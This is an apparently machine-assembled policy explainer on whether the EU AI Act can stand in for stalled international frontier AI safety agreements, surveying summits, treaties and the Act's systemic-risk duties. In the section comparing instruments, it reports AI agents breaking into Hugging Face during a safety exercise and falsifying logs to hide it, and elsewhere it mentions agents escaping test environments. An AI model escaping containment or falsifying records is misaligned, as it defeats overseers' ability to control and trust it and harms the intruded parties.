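# Can unilateral market regulation set frontier AI safety obligations where international negotiations stall?

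## What would it take for one market's rules to replace an international agreement?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. The term has no fixed technical threshold, so a model counts as frontier only while it is about as capable as the best ones available. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to assess the risks of such models. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024), an archive copy of their promise, defines frontier AI as models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

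A small number of companies, mostly American or Chinese, develop frontier AI models and sell access to them across borders. Governments have discussed common safety rules since the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, but no treaty obliges developers to follow any. The European Union and several US states have passed laws that impose safety obligations. In July 2026, for instance, Illinois enacted a law requiring independent third-party audits of AI labs' safety practices, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Whether such laws, especially the EU's, can substitute for a treaty depends on what a treaty would do and on how one jurisdiction's rules come to govern conduct elsewhere.

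### Instruments, duties and pledges

Unilateral market regulation means rules that one jurisdiction makes alone and applies to companies doing business in its market, including foreign ones. The main example is the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which under *Article 2* applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A bilateral agreement is an arrangement between two governments, binding or not. For example, the United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). A multilateral agreement joins many governments, usually in a standing forum or at a summit. One example is the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), drawn up by the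 Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

Unlike a pledge, a binding duty is a legal obligation that an authority can enforce with a penalty or an order. At the Bletchley summit, four leading developers agreed to open their models for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Because the agreement was voluntary, the institute could not order them to comply or fine them. The legal scholar Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most regulators have issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations for AI, while the EU chose binding rules.

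It also matters whether a duty falls on companies or on states. An EU regulation binds companies directly, which no other instrument of international law does, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). The convention's articles begin "Each Party shall", and the Parties are states and the EU, so a developer owes nothing under it until some government turns the obligation into domestic law. Governments have a good deal of freedom in how they do that. When the EU ratified the convention in May 2026, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private actors through the AI Act, so inside the EU the multilateral agreement reaches companies through the unilateral law. Ukraine, on signing, promised only "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's log of the treaty's signatures and reservations, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*,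 records both declarations.

### The substitution argument

The substitution argument is the claim that one large market's rules can produce the safety duties that a treaty would have produced. It has five steps:

1. Every frontier developer wants access to the market.
2. The law attaches safety duties to that access.
3. Developers apply the duties to the model everywhere, including where no law requires it.
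4. The regulator enforces the duties.
5. Worldwide risk therefore falls without a treaty.

The argument fails if any step fails, which makes it more fragile than it sounds in a single sentence. Someone who thinks each step 80% likely, given that the earlier ones hold, should put the whole chain at about 33%. At 90% a step the total is still only 59%. (These numbers illustrate how the chain behaves; they are not estimates.)

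EU rules may lower some risks from some developers even if one lab stays out of Europe, and that could be well worth having. But they would not replace a treaty, because a large part of the reason for wanting one is to bind developers that would rather not take part. A treaty would also fail to bind such developers in any state that refused to sign.

For one market's rules to replace an international agreement, access to that market would have to matter to every developer. A company that earns nothing in the EU has little to lose there, and one that does sell there can still hold back particular products. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) reports that Apple and Meta both chose not to release their latest AI models in Europe, citing the unpredictability of its regulation. Attaching duties to market access is easier, because a legislature controls how its own laws are written.

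Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through market forces and imitation. The effect is de facto when companies apply the EU's rules in other markets where no law requires it, and de jure when other lawmakers adopt rules modelled on the EU's. The argument that one market's rules could replace an international agreement rests on the de facto effect, although copying by other lawmakers would strengthen that effect by leaving developers fewer lenient markets to design for. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) says the Act's requirements spread through firms that "standardize on the strictest applicable regime".

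A firm would apply one market's rules everywhere mostly to save money. A company that wants a separate version for Europe may have to change a basic feature early in development and then maintain two sets of technology in parallel, which *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) calls early forking. If that costs more than selling the compliant version everywhere, the company will sell only the compliant version. In Bradford's theory, the outcome also depends on the size of the market, the regulator's capacity and the kind of product.

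How far one market's rules spread probably depends on what they require. If a developer tests a model once for dangerous capabilities, the results are informative about that model in every country. But a company can filter the model's answers for European users alone. Paperwork falls somewhere between these cases. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, imagines a compliance team at a frontier lab preparing its first safety report for the EU and choosing between a package for Europe alone and one that regulators elsewhere could also accept.

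A market must be able to enforce its rules as well as enact them. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models, could begin to enforce them only from August 2026. During that year, the office could not sanction a developer that ignored them.

Even if all of this holds, the rules lower worldwide risk only if they impose the right duties and cover the dangerous conduct. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, summarises a similar point that Marco Almada and Anca Radu make about human rights. They accept that the AI Act might become a global standard, but object that it pursues fundamental rights with the much narrower tools of product-safety law, so its success abroad could spread a method that does not protect those rights. The same worry applies to frontier safety.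 If every lab in the world published a safety framework (a document that states which severe risks the lab tests for and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold), risk would fall only as far as the frameworks changed what the labs do.

### Five tests for comparing instruments

The table below compares one instrument of each kind on five points that bear on whether one can replace another: whom it binds, which conduct it covers, at what stage of a model's life it applies, how anyone checks compliance, and how easily a government can undo it. The bilateral example is the channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to establish in September 2026, described in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. It is closer to frontier safety than the 2024 nuclear accord, which concerns a single military use.

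| Test | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | US–China incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU, including foreign ones | States that ratify it, and the EU | The two governments |
| Which conduct does it cover? | Supply and use of AI in the EU, except systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law; defence is outside, and national security is optional | Communication about dangerous incidents |
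| At what stage? | From release; research, testing and development before that are outside, except tests in real-world conditions | The whole life cycle, except research on systems not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with rights | Once an incident has happened |
| How does anyone check? | The AI Office supervises general-purpose models | Each Party reports within two years and sets up its own independent oversight | Not settled when the two sides announced it |
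| How easily can a government undo it? | The EU can amend it without asking anyone else | A Party can leave at about three months' notice | Either side can stop using it |

The stage at which a rule applies matters more for frontier AI than for most products. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents (models that act on their own through software tools) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. A rule that begins to apply when a product goes on sale may come too late for an event like this, which happened during testing. A treaty with a research exemption might do no better.

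The Council of Europe's AI convention shows that treaties do not always come with strong checks on compliance. Its text provides no fine or other penalty for a Party that breaks its obligations, and two Parties in dispute are to negotiate or find some other peaceful means of settling it. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no date of entry into force beside the EU's ratification. The AI Act looks strong compared with this convention, though any market regulation would look weak compared with a perfect treaty that had inspectors and sanctions. The fair comparison is with a treaty that the governments concerned might plausibly sign.

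The convention is also easy to leave, but hard to change because an amendment takes effect only after all Parties have accepted it. The AI Act is easier to amend, which makes it easier to adapt to new technology but also easier to weaken. EU lawmakers have already added a paragraph to Article 2 that allows the Commission to limit certain duties on high-risk systems where other product laws protect people equally well. Bilateral arrangements can lapse. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue with China, and that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". The US and Chinese governments returned to the subject in 2026.

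### Where competition between regulators can end

One market's rules replacing an international agreement is only one possible outcome of a contest between regulators. Lancieri and his co-authors describe that contest as a game in which a government first regulates conduct on its own territory. A company can then comply, leave, or move the regulated activity abroad and keep serving the same customers. Google, for example, scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and Europeans could still use the service. The government can tolerate this or extend its law to conduct abroad, as the United States and the EU did when they began to prosecute foreign cartels that raised prices at home. The AI Act covers conduct abroad from the start. Other governments then respond, and companies can reward the lenient ones with jobs and investment.

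In Lancieri and colleagues' model, the result depends on how far governments disagree about the right rules and how much companies lose by making different versions for different places. If adapting a product is cheap, many local regimes can coexist. In consumer protection, for example, companies sell similar goods in the United States and Europe under different warranties. A frontier developer would then meet the EU's safety duties for its EU product and choose its own practices elsewhere. If separate rules are costly and governments are willing to compromise, they may harmonise their rules, as competition authorities partly did through the International Competition Network and the OECD. For frontier AI, harmonisation would be the international agreement itself, or something near it.

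When governments do not agree but companies still want a single product, one jurisdiction's rule can prevail everywhere. This outcome, unilateral imposition, is the only one of the four in which one market's rules replace an international agreement. In the paper's example, the EU required USB-C charging ports, and Apple put them on its new phones worldwide from the iPhone 15 onwards, though it could have kept its Lightning port outside Europe. In the remaining outcome, fragmentation, governments insist on their own rules even if companies lose the benefits of scale, and some companies leave. Google and Meta have withdrawn services from several countries rather than comply with rules on online content.

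The iPhone case depended on other governments not feeling strongly about the Lightning port, a condition the five steps leave unstated. The substitution argument covers developers and a regulator, but a company can apply one market's rules abroad only if governments there allow it. If a developer's home government ordered it to follow different rules, a single worldwide version could become illegal even if it were still the cheapest option. Lancieri and colleagues also stress that the outcomes can mix. A developer might follow the EU's safety testing rules worldwide but each market's own rules for incident reporting.

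### Who thinks what

Some writers hold that unilateral rules can substitute for a treaty, or at least describe how they could. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both a de facto and a de jure Brussels Effect were likely for parts of the EU's AI Act. They were assessing the Commission's first proposal, which had no specific duties for general-purpose models, though they thought the effect might extend to such models too. Bradford wrote in 2023, as quoted by Crum, that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, said in 2024 that the Act could set a global standard. All three claims are about how rules spread. Arguing that unilateral rules can replace a treaty means also claiming that this spread would be enough.

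Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue that one market's rules cannot replace an international agreement on AI. They expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, rather than a Brussels Effect or general harmonisation, because governments increasingly treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. An international consensus that AI threatens humanity and calls for safeguards like those on nuclear weapons is the one thing they name that could change this. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, is sceptical because few countries have copied the EU's AI Act, and it cites the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo's view that the Act is too complex to serve as a template. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a milder doubt, that the effect is less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media.

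On the third view, unilateral rules are a step towards an agreement. Crum sees the EU as one regulator among several that watch one another and borrow what works, which may lead to common rules over time without anyone imposing them. Siegmann and Anderljung partly share this view, since they expect that the EU may promote its law as a blueprint in international negotiations. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and China would each need a domestic system requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on which incidents to tell each other about.

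## What have international negotiations on frontier AI produced?

Between the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and December 2026, governments produced several declarations, a United Nations scientific panel and one treaty on AI. None of these puts a binding duty on a frontier developer. The table lists the main texts from before autumn 2026.

| Forum and date | Who agreed | What they agreed | Legal force |
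|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process, October 2023 | The G7 governments | Guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | None |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and countries should study the risks together | None |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish and follow safety frameworks | None |
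| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | 21 signatories by June 2026 | AI must respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binds its Parties once in force |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | AI should be inclusive and sustainable | None |
| UN General Assembly, August 2025 | All member states | To create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue | Sets up both bodies but imposes no safety rules |
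| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US | To spread the benefits of AI | None |

### Four summits

At Bletchley, the United States and China signed the same declaration about catastrophic risk. They have not since done so at any forum so clearly focused on safety. The governments at Bletchley agreed on no rules, but they commissioned a scientific report on the risks, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led from the start. In Seoul six months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work towards common thresholds for severe risks. China did not sign, and governments set no common thresholds at the next summit.

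The Paris summit dealt more with investment and access to AI than with safety. The New Delhi declaration of 2026 was voluntary too, and mostly about economic and social benefits. More governments signed as the safety content shrank, so the growth in signatories is poor evidence that the summits were moving towards a safety treaty.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The most specific safety text from any of the summits is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises by companies rather than states. The first 16 companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu. No law on frontier AI had that geographical reach in 2024.

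Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. According to ETO AGORA's archive copy of the commitments, each company agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it would keep each model below them and what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not reduce the risk enough, it would not develop or deploy the model.

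The last promise is stronger than anything governments have agreed among themselves. It also applies before there is any product to regulate, when a law tied to market access is weakest. But each company chooses its own thresholds. It may consult the government of the country where it is established, but it does not need anyone's approval. A company could therefore keep the promise while setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

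Outsiders also have trouble checking whether companies keep the commitments. The companies promised to be open about how they carry them out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company decides when that exception applies. Several signatories missed the Paris deadline and faced no penalty, and a company can rewrite its framework at any time. The commitments probably did more to establish what a safety framework should contain than to constrain any particular company.

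### The G7

In the Hiroshima process, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. In the code, the governments ask developers to test advanced systems, report their limitations and guard against misuse, but companies are not legally required to follow it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, later began collecting reports in which companies describe how they apply the code.

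The G7 returned to the subject in June 2026, when its leaders had lunch with AI executives at their summit in France. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an international forum, possibly led by the United States, that could set standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that no binding outcome followed.

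The governments wanted access to AI models as well as safety. The week before, the Trump administration had shut off foreign access to two Anthropic models on security grounds, and an OpenAI executive told reporters that common standards could be a path to continued access. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes leaders working on a "trusted partners" scheme. A government that agrees to safety standards to keep its access to American models may care more about that access than about the standards.

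### The Council of Europe convention

The convention is the only one of these texts that can bind states, but its negotiators left governments discretion over two areas important to frontier AI, private companies and national security. A Party must apply the convention to its own public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it can either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks by other means that serve the treaty's purpose. A Party may also choose not to apply the convention to national security. A government could therefore ratify the convention without passing any new law for a lab that trains models on its own account.

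Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), drawing on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, reports that in September 2026, two years after the convention opened for signature, it had only one of the five ratifications it needs, from the EU. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed but not ratified.

Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments gain a reputation for supporting it without having to change much at home. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not act to defeat a treaty's object and purpose, but this obligation is much weaker than a duty to test models.

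Ratification is slow partly because of procedures such as parliamentary votes and legal reviews. Portfolio also gives a political reason: once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will interpret it and monitor how governments carry it out. The conference will have no power to punish anyone, but over time it could build shared expectations that governments would find awkward to ignore.

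### The United Nations

The UN has two bodies for AI, and neither can make rules. Finlay (2026) reports in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance was to open in Geneva the following week. The panel supplies evidence, and governments use the dialogue to discuss how to respond. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led the Geneva session on safe AI, wanted the meeting to produce a shared commitment to building scientific consensus, a much smaller step than negotiating a safety treaty.

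In September the panel published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, and the Security Council heard from Bengio and from AI companies. Many Council members said its work should not intrude on other UN agencies that deal with AI, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. The author, a former OECD official, complains that nobody is responsible because so many bodies are involved.

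### Autumn 2026

Negotiations sped up after the summer, when AI agents broke out of test environments and the heads of several labs called for slower development. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The president of the European Commission signed it, as did leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

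Under the call, companies would accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would also "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

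"Explore" is a cautious verb, and the signatories took on few obligations of their own. The call is not binding, creates no agency and names no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

President Trump spoke to the General Assembly on the Tuesday, the day after the Finnish president's office published the call. (Some reports, including Karadeglija (2026), *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, put both events on the same day.) He said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were on their way to the UN to ask for international oversight,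 as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. The US government was therefore more opposed to international rules than two of the companies they would bind.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has separately proposed a "technology stability board" like the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and which he once chaired. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they do what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The Financial Stability Board can only make recommendations, which its members carry out through their own laws. A similar AI board could find a model dangerous, but only a regulator with powers under national or EU law could stop its release.

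On 9 November, at the initiative of French President Emmanuel Macron, governments and companies issued a further text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Canada published the same text as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised to disclose known risks and build in ways of shutting models down. A public directory is to hold non-sensitive evaluation results. The Élysée's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, according to *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

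Britain, which had not signed the September call, joined the November meeting and said it would put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but said states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Her reservation matters because governments can share test results for years without agreeing on what developers must do about them.

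By 3 December the technology stability board was still a proposal. Solomon told reporters that it had become more urgent and that Canada was "working with our allies", but he did not answer directly when they asked whether the board would be set up, according to Global News (2026).

### Why the talks stall

The two countries with the most capable AI developers are competing with each other. Both governments have rejected calls to slow down because doing so would put them at a strategic and economic disadvantage, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială* reports that the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said he favoured cooperation on AI, but that Washington would not let others regulate American companies so much that they failed to outpace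 China.

Competition better explains why countries have not agreed to slow down than why they have not agreed on modest safety rules. A country could lose its lead by pausing, but a duty to report accidents would burden it very little. The US–China incident channel is one modest step. China's president, Xi Jinping, urged international cooperation on AI in July, though China did not sign the September call.

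Trump rejected international control of AI in principle, an objection that goes beyond competition with China. But his administration has talked to China and joined the G7 discussion of a forum that the United States might lead, so it may object mostly to institutions it would not control. If so, a narrower body with a large American role has a better chance than the UN agency that Norway and Finland have in mind. Other governments might then doubt that such a body would ever restrain an American company.

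Procedural rules also make agreement harder. The G7 can issue a joint text only if every member accepts it, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a binding resolution. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The 20 countries behind the September call could still make a treaty among themselves, but it would not include the home governments of most frontier developers, and without those governments inspectors could not count on getting into the labs.

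The IPS Journal essay argues that governments can create institutions quickly when they want to. Its examples are the International Energy Agency, founded after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. The United States backed both. But the essay also cites the 15 per cent minimum corporate tax that countries agreed through the OECD in 2021, an effort that unravelled when Trump returned to office and withdrew the United States.

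Even willing governments would have trouble checking compliance. IAEA inspectors can measure stocks of uranium and plutonium, which are physical and hard to produce in secret, but a trained model is a set of files that a company can copy. Evaluators can't measure a model's dangerous capabilities directly, so they have to test for them, and a test may miss a capability that a better one would reveal. Inspectors would probably find it easier to count chips than to judge models, because large training runs need data centres, which are difficult to hide.

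Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing takes skilled people and time. A regulator in a single market has the same problem. The Future Society, CeSIA and other groups warn in an open letter that the EU's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A law at least lets the regulator demand documents from providers. The lack of good tests is a reason to doubt strong claims for either market regulation or international agreements.

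### Whether "stalled" is the right word

Some people who work on AI governance would say that this account measures the wrong thing. Finlay argues that shared science makes lasting action possible, and she compares governments today to someone regulating road safety without speed limits, crash tests or an agreed definition of a car. On this view, the scientific panel and the network of national AI safety institutes are real progress, because a rule about dangerous capabilities is useless until people agree on how to measure them.

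The September call proposes that states meet when models cross capability thresholds, which someone must first define. Countries that dislike each other's laws can still use each other's test results. A sceptical government may find it harder to dismiss a panel that all UN members created than a report from one company or regulator.

AI has the beginnings of shared knowledge but no agreement on obligations, whereas Finlay's own example had both. She credits the International Civil Aviation Organization, founded in 1944, with replacing a patchwork of national rules and helping to reduce accident rates. Governments created that organisation by treaty, and they accepted obligations as well as sharing knowledge.

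In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to set thresholds and to withhold any model they could not make safe enough. In Paris in 2026, companies promised shutdown mechanisms and disclosure of known risks. The Paris text adds a public directory of results, which could prove useful, but it is no more enforceable than the Seoul text. Comparing the two is only a rough test of progress, but if the talks had been moving steadily towards binding duties, they should have produced at least a draft of one in two and a half years.

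"Stalled" therefore seems a fair description of negotiations on binding safety duties, but not of scientific cooperation. The description may also become outdated. From June to November 2026, governments and companies proposed a standards forum, a UN institution and a technology stability board. These proposals were more ambitious about building institutions than the earlier summits had been, though none of the three bodies existed by early December.

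### The EU's case for global rules

EU officials want an international agreement as well as the AI Act. Virkkunen said in Dublin on 11 September that global rules were really needed. She said EU law requires companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model, but there is no such requirement worldwide. The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026) reports that António Costa, who chairs the EU leaders' meetings, made a similar appeal at the UN General Assembly and wanted the UN to have a central role.

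According to EFE's *Vicepresidenta de la CE no ve realista un acuerdo global*, European Commission Vice-President Virkkunen thinks a global deal to slow AI down is unrealistic because there is always someone willing to speed up. She would rather have governments agree on common safety rules, especially for cybersecurity, and keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

Her view counts against the substitution argument, since she speaks for the institution that enforces the AI Act, but it is not conclusive. The EU would gain from global rules even if its own law worked perfectly, because global rules would make foreign competitors bear the same costs as European companies. Officials also have diplomatic reasons not to claim that the EU can regulate the world by itself.

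The Commission renewed its push in November, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that Brussels hopes a weakened Trump will make a global pact more likely. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress was a chance to discuss global AI governance, though it would take time. It may take a long time, because the president negotiates treaties and the Senate approves them only by a two-thirds majority. Congress can pass domestic safety laws, so the election makes American legislation more likely than an American signature on a treaty.

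A week after Trump's UN speech, Virkkunen acknowledged in Brussels that the United States did not want international regulation and said that the EU would keep pressing for agreements on AI safety while continuing to apply its own rules. The Armenian site mitk.am reported her remarks in *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին* (2026).

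## What does the EU require of frontier developers, and how is it enforced?

The rules that Virkkunen promised to keep applying form one chapter of the AI Act. They cover every general-purpose AI model on the EU market, but the safety duties apply only to providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier AI. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

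A model's provider is normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Companies that fine-tune someone else's model (train it further for their own purposes) become providers only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The duties therefore fall mainly on a small number of developers rather than on the many businesses that use their models.

### How a model enters the strictest category

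Under *Article 51* of the Act, as amended up to 27 July 2026, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", as measured by suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also decide that another model has equivalent capabilities or impact, and it can change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

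The amount of computation used in training is a rough guide to danger, since a smaller model may be better at hacking than a larger one. But a developer can calculate that amount from its plans, before there is a finished model to test. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, so a company planning a very large training run may have to give notice before the run ends.

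When notifying the Commission, a provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently supported, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider did not notify it, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, which has 60 experts according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. After designation, the provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons.

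### What the provider must then do

Article 53 sets the basic duties for providers of all general-purpose models. They must document how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found, and give the AI Office this documentation on request. They must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

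Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, so a frontier developer can't avoid these duties by making its model free and open-source.

Article 55 sets out the safety duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, record serious incidents and report them to the authorities, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from cyberattack. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a similar but shorter list. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the Commission has in mind risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, a model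 escaping human control, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

These duties are broad, and Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk may remain. Developers also don't need approval before releasing a model, unlike drug companies, which need it before selling a medicine. Virkkunen said in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, as AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. Under the Act, though, the company decides whether to release a model, and the Commission can step in only afterwards.

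### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out the requirements in detail and gives providers a way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

In the July 2025 version, that chapter turns the general duties of Article 55 into two documents. The first is a company-wide safety framework that defines risk tiers, usually by what a model can do, and states which precautions the company will take when a model reaches each tier and who is responsible for them. The second is a report on each model that describes the risks the company identified, the tests it ran, the precautions it took and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company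 must normally give the AI Office this report by the time the model goes on the market.

The chapter also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model may have been involved:

| Kind of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
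| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Much of this resembles what companies promised in Seoul in 2024. A signatory still chooses its own risk tiers and could set them too high. But under the Act, the framework goes to a regulator that can ask for the evidence behind it and decide that it falls short of the law.

Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The requirement for outside testers comes from the Code, while Article 55 mentions only evaluation and adversarial testing. A company that has not signed the Code may therefore be better able to dispute the requirement.

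### Who signed, and what refusal changes

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta has the same legal duties as the others. Under Article 53, a provider that does not follow an approved code or a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Article 55 applies the same rule to the safety duties. Meta therefore has to design its own way of meeting the law and persuade the Commission that it is good enough. xAI has to do this only for transparency and copyright.

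Under Article 53, providers that follow the Code can rely on it as evidence that they comply with the Act until a harmonised European standard exists, but they do not get the legal presumption of compliance that comes with meeting such a standard. A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code does not face a fine for that alone, because the Commission can fine companies only for infringing the Act or obstructing its enforcement. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine, so a signatory might receive a lower one.

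By refusing to sign the Code, Meta gave up a convenient way of proving compliance and perhaps some leniency. These losses are modest because the Code matters less than the law behind it. Meta must still show by other means that it complies with that law, whereas a company that ignored the Seoul commitments had no such duty.

### The enforcement ladder

Enforcement starts with informal talks. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice". The AI Office has held these talks with providers since 2025 and may use its formal powers where they are not enough.

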